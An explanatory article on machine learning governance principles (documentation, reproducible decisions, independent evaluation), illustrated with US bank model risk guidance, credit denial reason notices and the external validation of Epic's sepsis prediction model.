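# Governance principles for machine learning: documentation, checkable decisions and independent evaluation

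## Three principles and how governance frameworks state them

Machine learning is a way of making software that derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A lender can train a model on old loans and use it to score new applicants, and a hospital can train one on old patient records to identify patients at risk. Machine learning governance consists of the laws, standards and company rules about who may build and use such systems, under what conditions, and who is responsible for the harm they cause.

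Proposals for governing machine learning vary widely in length and legal force, but three demands recur. Developers should document what a system is for and what could go wrong with it. They should keep records that let others reconstruct and test important decisions. People who did not build the system should evaluate it. The framework that the OCC (2026), the US national bank supervisor, wrote for bank examiners has similar headings: defined purpose, documentation and auditability, and independent challenge.

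All three principles respond to the same difficulty, which is that outsiders, and often the developers too, cannot see why a model produced a given output. The cause is partly technical, because the rules a model learns may take the form of millions of numbers. *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022), written for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, lists four other causes. People may not know that a company used their data. Disclosure may cost too much, it may reveal trade secrets or help people game the system, and it may breach privacy. Better algorithms would not remove any of these four causes, but rules about records and access might.

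### Documentation

Documentation means a dated written record of what a system is for, what its developers built it from, how they tested it, which risks they foresaw and who accepted those risks. Burt, Shirrell and colleagues, in *Beyond Explainability*, a 2018 guide for lawyers and data scientists, want every project to start with such a record. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* contains a long list of questions for the people who write one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, adds items on risk and responsibility. Put together, these sources give an adequate record roughly the following contents:

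- the intended uses and users, and the uses the developer rules out
- the outcomes the developer wants, the ones it wants to avoid, and the assumptions behind both
- the measure of success, and the result below which the system will not go into use
- the data: where it came from, what personal information it contains, which groups it covers badly
- the model's version, date and method, the alternatives the team considered, and any accuracy it gave up for a model that people can follow (or the reverse)
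- each test: who ran it, at what stage, on what data, and how the team responded
- the risks that remain, including any that nobody measured
- the person who accepted those risks, and the steps for taking the system out of use

The item on unmeasured risks comes from NIST. It is easy to leave out because a record of test results has no obvious place to list tests that nobody ran.

The Partnership on AI warns that a company could hide key information among many less important disclosures. It also points out that a one-page summary may suit a consumer but be useless to an auditor, so a developer may need more than one document.

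Teams have to record the goal, the measure and the failing score before the results come in. McGregor and Hostetler (2023) write in *Data-Centric Governance* that teams commonly state their requirements only in words at the design stage and add numbers after much of the engineering is done. By then they know what the available data can measure and what their chosen approach can reach, and the requirement drifts to match. Suppose a hospital wants software that finds 90% of the fractures in its X-rays, and the finished product finds 82%. The product has failed if the team recorded the 90% requirement in advance. Otherwise, someone will suggest that 82% compares well with what a tired doctor would find. That may be true, but nobody can tell whether the team would have said the same of 75%.

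A developer can also mislead readers without saying anything false by reporting only the measure on which its system looks good. Suppose a useless system has one chance in twenty of looking good by luck on any single measure. Over twenty independent measures, its chance of looking good on at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real measures overlap, which lowers the figure. In the playbook that accompanies its framework, NIST advises developers to record how they chose their metrics and which others they considered but did not use.

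A goal set in the first month of a project may turn out to be wrong. The developer can then revise it, provided it keeps the old version, dates the new one and gives the reason for the change. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft for NIST, recommend writing documentation throughout a model's life rather than waiting until the model is largely complete. They add that staff often behave differently when they expect their decisions to become visible, though they give no figures for the effect. If so, documentation would be useful even if few people read it.

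### Checkable decisions

A decision is checkable when someone who did not make it can reconstruct and test it from the records. The principle covers a model's decisions about people, such as whether an applicant gets an apartment, and a developer's decisions about a model, most importantly whether to release it.

A hypothetical landlord uses a screening model that gives each applicant a risk score between 0 and 1, and turns down anyone who scores 0.60 or above. An applicant scores 0.62 in March and complains in September. By then the applicant's file has changed, the vendor has retrained the model, and the landlord has moved the cutoff to 0.65, so running the applicant through the September system would not show how the March decision was made. An investigator needs the exact inputs the model received, the version that ran, and the cutoff in force that day. With those, the investigator can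 reproduce the 0.62 score and move on to more useful questions, such as whether the applicant's monthly income was really $4,200 and not the $2,400 in the saved inputs. The investigator also needs the reasons the landlord gave at the time and the name of the person who could have overruled the score.

Baeza-Yates and Matthews ask managers to record data, models, algorithms and decisions so that auditors can replicate results when someone suspects harm. Burt and colleagues ask whether developers can reproduce the model both as it now exists and as it was when it first went into use. The Partnership on AI recommends that teams note where they save their random seeds, the numbers that fix the random steps in training, because without them even the developer may be unable to rebuild the same model. A successful rerun proves that the model gave the score, but not that the score was right or fair.

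Because a release decision cannot be rerun, a reviewer can only compare the company's reasons with the evidence it had at the time. The record therefore has to include those reasons, the test results, the limit the company had set, the unresolved risks, any staff objections, and the name of whoever made the decision. NIST's framework places responsibility with executive leadership. It also calls for a determination of whether the system achieves its stated objectives and whether deployment should proceed.

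Reasons need particular care because people can come up with them after making a decision. Baeza-Yates and Matthews distinguish explanations from "after-the-fact rationalizations", which do not reflect the evidence or the process behind the conclusion. Software can produce these as easily as people can. One common kind of explanation tool records a model's inputs and outputs, without examining its internals, and fits a simpler rule that gives nearly the same outputs. This rule is easy to read, but the model may have produced its outputs in a different way.

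Suppose the landlord's model relies on zip codes, and nearly everyone in the zip codes it marks down also has a short rental history. A rule about rental history will then match the model's decisions almost every time, and the rejection letter will cite a short rental history, which is a plausible reason but the wrong one. The investigator can check this by loading the saved version and changing one input at a time. If the score stays at 0.62 when only the rental history changes, and falls when only the zip code changes, the letter gave a false reason. Burt and colleagues recommend altering sensitive inputs in this way to see how much the model depends on them, and they name zip codes as a possible stand-in for traits such as race. The test can still miss some dependencies, since some models respond only when two inputs change together. Asking a chatbot why it gave an answer is a weaker check,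 because the reply is another output that itself needs checking.

How much explanation to demand is disputed. Burt and colleagues hold that accuracy and explainability often conflict, and they want any loss of explainability to be a deliberate choice that the team documents. Baeza-Yates and Matthews hold that in many cases there is no such trade-off, and that a more explainable system may be preferable where the stakes are high. Both can be right about different problems, which is a good reason to record which alternatives the team tried. Baeza-Yates and Matthews also hold organizations responsible for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even when nobody can explain those decisions in detail.

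### Independent evaluation

Independent evaluation is testing or review by people who did not develop the system and whose pay and position do not depend on the result. The developer is commonly called the first party, a customer or contractor with a stake in the system is a second party, and an outsider with no stake is a third party. An audit is an evaluation made against a stated standard or claim and ending in a reported finding. Compliance audits check only whether a company followed the rules, so a company with an unsafe system can pass one.

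Third parties and outsiders are not always independent. NIST's "third-party entities" include vendors and developers who supply another organization, so a firm that sells training data counts as a third party despite its obvious stake. An audit firm that the developer hires is formally an outsider, but it may hope to be hired again the next year.

Many organizations try to get some of the benefit of independent evaluation in-house. Burt and colleagues describe three "lines of defense". Data scientists build and test the model, validators and lawyers review the work, and further reviews follow at least every six months. The validators are data scientists who also build models on other projects, which gives them expertise and some distance from the model under review. But they have the same employer as the model's builders, and a colleague whose model they reject may later review theirs.

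Independent evaluation is useful even when developers are honest. McGregor and Hostetler explain that a well-meaning team can spoil its own test data by comparing several models on it and keeping the one with the best score, because this already begins to fit the system to the test. They propose that a separate team, possibly external auditors, hold data the developers have never seen and control the release of scores so that the scores do not reveal the data. NIST says only that independent review can make testing more effective and mitigate internal biases and conflicts of interest.

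Access limits what an evaluator can find. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs. They can send the landlord's model ten thousand invented applicants who differ only by zip code and count the refusals, but they will miss the pattern if they never think of zip codes. White-box access also includes the model's internal workings, so the evaluator can trace a pattern to its cause and search more directly for failures. Neither level includes the training data, the test logs or the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. The evaluator has to obtain those separately and cannot judge a company's decisions without them.

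Baeza-Yates and Matthews ask developers to provide interfaces for outside testing and to drop contract terms that discourage testers from publishing. They accept that privacy, trade secrets and the danger of gaming can justify giving access only to qualified people, but not limiting third-party scrutiny.

### Why each principle needs the others

An evaluator needs a stated goal to test against. McGregor and Hostetler illustrate this with two invented companies, G-Corp and N-Corp, which both list "fairness across demographic groups" in their product requirements. G-Corp defines fairness as statistically equivalent error rates across the groups and collects test data for each group. N-Corp doesn't define it. N-Corp's reviewers approve the model after checking that it takes no sensitive traits as inputs, but the model then treats groups unequally because it uses the user's location, which correlates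 with those traits. The reviewers were separate from the engineers, but they had neither a definition of fairness nor the data to detect the problem. Because the example is invented, it shows how such a failure could happen but isn't evidence of how often it does.

An unchecked record is weak evidence, because a company can write a complete, well-organized record that is wrong, and a reader who has only the document cannot tell. To find out, the reader would have to repeat a test, rerun some decisions, or notice that the risk assessment is dated after the launch. Baeza-Yates and Matthews warn organizations against using transparency to legitimize a system or shift responsibility to others.

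McGregor and Hostetler go further and hold that a system "not governed with data" is not governed at all. They consider manual review and paperwork necessary for many systems but insufficient, and think developers should also turn requirements into datasets and automatic tests, and rerun the tests after every change. This is persuasive for error rates, but it seems too strong for the decision whether to build a system in the first place, which no test set will settle.

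### The wording of the main texts

The ACM's US policy council issued an earlier statement in January 2017, with seven principles: awareness, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. It already called for records of models, data and decisions that auditors could use when harm was suspected, but it left validation to the institutions that use the algorithms. The 2022 statement has nine principles and gives outsiders a larger role. Baeza-Yates and Matthews would require independent verification for systems with a critical impact on life and well-being, and they ask developers to facilitate third-party testing in the public interest. They use weaker language for documentation, writing that developers "are encouraged" to record how they selected their data and models.

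The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. These principles are more general. Under them, the people and organizations that build and run AI systems are accountable for those systems and should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that someone can analyze the outputs and answer inquiries. People adversely affected by a system should be able to challenge the result. The principles contain no general requirement for outside evaluation.

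ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing an organization. A company that adopts it assigns roles, assesses the impact of its systems, keeps documents, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside body can certify the company's management system, but the certificate does not show that any particular model works. The standard overlaps considerably with NIST's approach. NIST hosts a table that matches the two texts item by item. For example, it pairs NIST's item on third-party risks with ISO controls titled "Allocating responsibilities" and "Suppliers".

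NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, is the most detailed of these texts on who should do what inside an organization. It has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each with a list of outcomes. Under Map 1.1, organizations understand and document "intended purposes, potentially beneficial uses, context-specific laws, norms and expectations". Under Measure 1.3, regular assessments involve "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers", "independent assessors" or both. A company can therefore meet Measure 1.3 by using engineers from another team, without involving anyone from outside.

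All of these texts are voluntary, unlike the European Union's AI Act, which is law. A contract or a statute can make a voluntary text binding, but NIST says the actions in its framework are not a checklist and users may choose the ones that suit them. In 2023, NIST also left it to future evaluations to determine whether the framework works.

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework, according to a notice on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, but had not published a new version by early December 2026. RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a compliance guide from March, traces the revision to the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 and expects NIST to remove some wording but keep the four functions. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, President Trump ordered federal agencies on September 29, 2026, to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a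 change that leaves existing legal definitions alone for now. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), in its version of September 30, 2026, still lists the framework under its old name.

Two newer NIST drafts deal directly with testing and documentation. NIST took comments on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) until October 6 and on the documentation templates by Amironesei and Dunietz until September 16. It intends to submit the templates to standards bodies as the basis of a voluntary standard.

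The templates require little. For a model, the only required field is the one that identifies it. Information on governance is recommended, while intended use, training and evaluation are optional. An annex offers a default profile with more requirements, but organizations may use a different one. An organization could therefore follow the basic template without stating what the model is for or whether anyone tested it. The draft also leaves out whole systems, meaning the model together with the filters and other software around it, because NIST judges documentation practice at that level less mature. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, had asked for clearer guidance on documenting systems, as reported in CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. This omission matters because the public uses systems and seldom uses a model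 on its own.

### Questions to ask of any case

Principles this general settle little until it is clear who carries them out. Six questions show who does this, whether the system belongs to a bank, a city or an AI company.

- Who writes the record, and when? The developer knows most about the system and also has most to lose from a frank account of it.
- Who may read it? Amironesei and Dunietz expect public documents to contain less than those for customers or regulators, so a thin public version may have a fuller one behind it.
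- Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays? In another of McGregor and Hostetler's stories, G-Corp pays its auditor extra to become the "evaluation authority" for the whole market, and then leads that market. They tell it as a success. A competitor might see a company buying the yardstick.
- What access does the evaluator get: outputs only, the model's internal workings, or the company's files and staff as well?
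- What may the evaluator publish, and who can redact it, that is, remove material before publication?
- What follows a bad finding? N-Corp's reviewers try to limit a product launch to the one country, out of thirty, for which the company has data, and their managers overrule them. Burt and colleagues ask reviewers to establish beforehand whether they have the authority to pull a model from use.

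## Bank credit models

US banks have used statistical models to decide on loans for decades, and for much of that time their supervisors have asked for documentation, checkable decisions and independent review. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued instructions for examining credit-scoring models in 1997. The Federal Reserve and the OCC set out their expectations most fully in April 2011, in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter that carried it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The three agencies replaced it in April 2026, but the new text keeps most of the 2011 ideas in a looser form, so this section starts with the older one.

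### The 2011 guidance

The agencies defined a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This covers a points table on paper as well as a neural network. It also covers a method based on expert opinion, provided the result is a number.

They saw two sources of risk. A model can contain errors, and people can use a sound model for the wrong purpose. For example, a score built from homeowners' records may work well for homeowners but badly for students, even if the mathematics is correct.

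Developers should start with a clear statement of purpose, then document the data, the theory, the alternatives they compared and the situations in which the model performs poorly. The record should be detailed enough for people unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works and which assumptions it depends on. Each bank should also keep an inventory of all its models, with any restrictions on their use, the people responsible for building and validating them, and the dates of past and planned validations. The agencies conceded that documentation takes time and that developers who know a model well may not see the point of it, so they advised banks to reward developers who do it well.

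Banks should log every change to a model's code. They should also track overrides, cases where a loan officer ignores or reverses the model's output, because a high override rate often means the model needs improvement.

The central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The agencies say it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus rises with loan volume lacks the incentive to challenge a model, and one who cannot follow the code lacks the competence. The fictional reviewers at N-Corp lacked influence, since their managers overruled them.

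Banks put this into practice through validation, which has three parts. The first is a review of the model's **conceptual soundness**, which validators carry out before the model goes into use and again after any material change. They examine the reasons for its design and choice of variables, compare it with other approaches, and test how its output changes when they vary the inputs, one at a time and several at once.

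**Ongoing monitoring** starts when the bank begins using the model. Staff check that the incoming data are still accurate, that nobody has changed the code without approval, and that the bank's customers and products still resemble those the model was built for. They also compare the model's output with a benchmark, such as another firm's model or data from a credit bureau.

**Outcomes analysis** compares the model's forecasts with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which uses data from a period not used to build the model. Because loans can take years to default, the agencies also recommend early-warning measures, but these don't replace back-testing once the outcomes are known.

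Banks should review every model at least once a year. If validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until they are fixed. If the deficiencies are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model.

### The 2026 replacement

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and FDIC on April 17, supersedes SR 11-7. The agencies cite their supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling. The OCC also rescinded the 1997 instructions on credit scoring and its examiners' booklet on models in its notice to banks, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

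| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any method that fits the definition | Only "complex" methods; excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules |
| Banks covered | All, with less work for small ones | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Documentation | Enough for a newcomer to understand the model | "Adequate", with no stated level of detail |
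| Use before validation | When validation is not feasible, with controls | Also for an urgent business need, with controls |
| Poor results | Redevelop the model, or reject it if the flaws are too severe | Consider adjusting or redeveloping the model |

The agencies also state that failure to follow the new guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act when poor model management leads a bank to break the law or adopt unsafe practices. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its credit model therefore has to connect that omission to a legal violation or an unsafe practice before objecting.

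The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which acts with some autonomy. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine-learning models. It applies to a conventional model that estimates default risk from an applicant's income and debts, but not to a language model that reads the same file and recommends refusing the loan. The agencies let each bank decide what controls the excluded systems need.

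Two opinion pieces in American Banker soon addressed this gap. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must sort out many concerns about AI for themselves, and *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks still have to manage those risks. In April, the agencies announced plans to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI.

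The examiner framework that the OCC published in November partly fills the gap, since it applies mostly to generative and agentic systems, including their use in credit decisions. It ties the strength of controls to the possible consequences of failure instead of technical sophistication, so a simple program that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. But the framework creates no enforceable standards for banks (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Neither federal text therefore requires a bank to have a generative credit model independently validated.

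State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

### How independent the validators are

Validators are usually bank employees who work outside the development team. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted them to have no responsibility for building or using the model and no stake in the verdict. The regulators allowed developers to do some of the validation work, provided an independent party reviewed it critically. They wanted independence to be judged by "actions and outcomes", including cases in which validation had led to a change in a model. This is a sensible test, because a validation team that approves two hundred models in a row has very little influence, unless the developers are unusually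 good.

Two more groups check the validators' work. Internal auditors check whether validation happened on time and whether the validators had the right incentives, and they report to the bank's board. Government examiners then inspect the bank and can demand its files. The OCC raises most of its budget from fees on the banks it supervises, so its examiners have financial ties to those banks, but a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot simply dismiss one who displeases it.

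An outside auditor with no stake in the bank would have a better incentive to report bad news than an employee. But the employee has most of the other advantages: access to the code, the loan files and the developers, knowledge of the business, and in a well-run bank the authority to restrict a model. The 2011 guidance permitted banks to hire outside validators but warned that these validators need time to understand a bank's data and systems. It also required someone inside the bank who could understand and evaluate their work. When a bank buys its model, even employees may have only black-box access, because vendors often keep their code secret.

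How much the difference matters depends on who an error harms. If a model underestimates defaults, the bank loses money, so its managers have good reason to want a frank validator. When a model refuses people who would have repaid, applicants bear most of the harm, and the bank loses only some profit it never sees. In-house validation is therefore better suited to finding bad loans than unfair refusals. The Federal Reserve and its partners made this imbalance worse in 2026 by defining model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". The 2011 definition covered adverse consequences in general.

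Outsiders such as applicants and researchers can't easily make up for this, because banks keep their validation reports internal and examination reports are confidential by law.

When examiners find a serious problem, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that the bank correct it. The OCC has revised its policy on these demands to focus on issues that materially affect a bank's safety, soundness or compliance with the law, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. But the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the bar for criticizing banks because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports.

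### Reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending and entitles refused applicants to the reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to send an adverse action notice. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The duty applies to all kinds of lenders, and European law contains related rights to an explanation.

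A traditional scorecard assigns points to each factor, so the lender can find the reasons for a denial by subtraction. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender can identify the factors that hurt an applicant most by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed, or with the average among all applicants.

The choice of comparison group can change which factor counts most against an applicant. Suppose an applicant earns 20 points for card balances and 30 for length of credit history. People who barely passed average 45 and 50 on these factors, so the applicant is 25 points short on card balances and 20 short on credit history, and card balances rank first. All applicants average 50 and 65, which makes the gaps 30 and 35 and puts credit history first. A notice that lists both factors will be much the same either way. But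 the commentary advises against giving more than four reasons, so in a model with dozens of factors, the comparison group can determine whether a factor is listed at all.

Many machine-learning models have no fixed points to subtract, because the effect of one input depends on the others. A common solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change. Suppose a model estimates a 3% default risk for a reference applicant with low card balances and a long-held job, and 10% for a refused applicant with high balances and a new job. Changing only the balances would raise the estimate from 3% to 5%, and changing only the job would raise it from 3% to 4%.

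- Card balances add 2 points if they change first and 6 if they change second, for an average of 4.
- The new job adds 1 point if it changes first and 5 if it changes second, for an average of 3.

The two averages add up to the full gap of 7 points, and the notice lists card balances first. The result still depends on the choice of reference applicant. It also doesn't show the applicant that fixing either problem alone would have been enough if the bank refuses anyone above 6%.

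In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, said that a lender could not excuse a failure to give reasons by arguing that its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand", as quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against picking reasons from the agency's sample form that did not reflect their actual reasons.

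The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on May 12, 2025. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* lists the circular on complex algorithms among them, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the one on sample forms. According to the summary accompanying the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and did not criticize the documents' reasoning in its notice. The act and the regulation still require specific reasons, with no exception for complex models. Lenders have lost an official interpretation of the law and probably have less reason to fear that the CFPB will enforce it.

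The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. According to the official summary in congress.wiki's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the changes took effect on July 21 and concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programs. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others, and regulators detect it by comparing large numbers of decisions. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency will no longer use such analyses under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. An individual notice cannot replace them because it contains only one person's result. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers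 sued over the changes on October 29.

### An invented example

A hypothetical bank uses a model to approve 5,000 personal loans, each with a predicted 4% chance of default within a year. It should expect 5,000 × 0.04 = 200 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is √(5,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 14. By the end of the year, 300 borrowers have defaulted, which is about seven standard deviations more than expected. Chance alone would almost never produce a difference that large.

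Borrowers do not default independently, though, because a wave of layoffs hits many of them at once. If the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults is ρ, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + 4,999ρ). A correlation of only 0.01 raises it from 14 to about 99, which puts 300 defaults one standard deviation above the forecast. The count alone therefore cannot show whether the model is inaccurate or the bank had a bad year.

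The validator therefore splits the loans by where they came from:

| Source of loans | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 4,000 | 160 | 165 |
| Partner website | 1,000 | 40 | 135 |

Nearly all of the excess defaults came through the website, where applicants typed in their own incomes and nobody checked them. A general downturn would probably have raised defaults in both groups.

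The record shows how this happened. According to the model's statement of purpose, the developers built it for branch customers whose pay slips the bank had seen. A memo from March shows that the head of lending extended it to the website without a new validation. The developers had also decided in advance that more than 240 defaults would trigger a review. Without the record, the bank might have spent months rebuilding a model that worked well in its branches.

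The reason notices contain no information about the 300 defaults, because those borrowers all got their loans. The bank refused one woman a loan in May and sent her a notice that gave too much existing debt as the reason. She had paid off her car loan in February, but the bank's data still included it. The notice gave her enough information to find the mistake and ask for a correction.

The validator would probably have missed her case, because the bank never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid. The bank could have refused 500 good customers without changing the default count. To look for such errors, a bank can approve a small random sample of applicants below its cutoff, or use credit bureau data to see how refused applicants managed loans from other lenders.

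### Compliance and cost

There is little public evidence on how well banks follow the guidance, mainly because examination reports are confidential, but some failures do become public. In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 appeared, JPMorgan Chase's model reviewers approved a new risk model for a unit that went on to lose more than $6 billion that year. The bank's 2013 report describes staff copying and pasting data between spreadsheets. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, as the modeler had intended, which probably made the unit's positions look safer than they were. The model was for trading, not loans, but SR 11-7 still applied, and it describes spreadsheets as particularly prone to model risk. One case can't establish a failure rate, but it shows that a large bank with a dedicated review team could miss a basic error.

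Other banks seem to have done more than the agencies intended. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* describes this as correcting earlier misinterpretations. The 2011 text called for a yearly review, which could simply confirm the previous validation, but a cautious bank or examiner might well have read this as requiring a full validation.

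The main complaint about the regime is that it is slow and requires too much paperwork. *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models* reports that when regulators asked banks for information about machine learning, some in the industry feared new rules that would hold back promising models for credit decisions. Delays matter because the bank keeps using its old model until the better one is approved. For a small bank with one purchased scorecard, the paperwork may cost more than any error it is likely to catch.

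Defenders can reply that the 2011 guidance already allowed for this. It tied the depth of validation to the bank's size and the model's importance, and it let banks use a model before full validation if they documented the gap and added controls. In the invented example, one page on the model's purpose and a check before the website launch might have prevented nearly a hundred defaults. The argument is strong for models that decide thousands of loans and weaker for minor ones, which supports the agencies' decision to focus on important models. It doesn't explain why the agencies dropped the requirement that a newcomer be able to understand the documentation.

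The agencies have loosened the written guidance while asking banks more questions. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that examiners have begun to raise AI in routine examinations. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people familiar with the matter who said regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners can keep these systems safe with tools they already have. The effect on lending will take time to measure, because many of the loans that banks have approved since April 2026 have not had time to default.

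## The Epic sepsis model in hospitals

A hospital that uses software to predict sepsis usually knows within days whether a prediction was right, while a bank may wait years to find out whether its credit model was right about a borrower. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and about one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has sepsis.

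Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model in 2018 to warn staff of likely cases of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a penalized logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of facts from the patient's record. It scores each patient from 0 to 100. The model came as part of Epic's records software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. By mid-2021 Epic counted 170 customers using the model, representing hundreds of hospitals. No independent researchers had yet published a large test of it.

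### What Epic had disclosed

Epic had disclosed some information about the model. It had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company says administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs. Customers could also read accuracy figures and information about the model's training on Epic's customer website.

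The researchers who later tested the model complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a customer could learn a good deal about the model, while a patient or a researcher elsewhere had little beyond some results that Epic had reported jointly with health systems. Even a customer with the complete formula could not tell from it how well the model would work on its own patients.

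### The Michigan test

In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, testing it on patients from outside the data used to build it. Their hospital was an Epic customer, so they were a second party in the usual terms. A customer may hope that a tool it already uses is good, but it has a stronger reason to find out if it isn't. The test required only the model's scores and the hospital's own patient records.

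*External validation shows Epic Sepsis Model is a poor predictor of sepsis* (Dai and Pratte, 2021) describes a test covering 27,697 adults and 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers identified sepsis by combining two definitions. One was the surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The other required a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours of each other. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or about 7%.

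The Michigan study's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documents, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

The AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients. To produce alerts, a hospital has to choose a cutoff, and Michigan used a score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. The published counts of stays, cases, alerts and missed cases are enough to fill in the whole table:

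| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model identified 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays (18% of the total), and 843 of those alerts (12%) were correct. Staff had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis, compared with about 15 if they had picked patients at random.

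Other measures from the same table look much better. The model classified 80% of stays correctly, and 95% of stays without an alert were free of sepsis. But software that never raised an alert would have classified 93% of stays correctly, because most patients don't get sepsis.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected to the cutoff. It said a score of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", and recommended a higher cutoff for ordinary doctors and nurses, after each hospital had tuned the tool to its needs. The objection is fair about false alarms, because a higher cutoff would have produced fewer of them. But a higher cutoff could not have caught any of the 1,709 missed cases, and would probably have missed more. It also could not have changed the AUC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff.

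Epic also pointed to 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time, whom the model would likely have identified and doctors might otherwise have missed. The Michigan researchers used the same 183 as evidence against the model, since they make up only 7% of all the sepsis cases. (Some accounts give the 7% as a share of the cases that doctors missed, which is a smaller group.) There was one such patient for every 38 hospital stays with an alert. Whether that justifies the time spent on alerts depends on what staff would otherwise do with it, which neither side measured.

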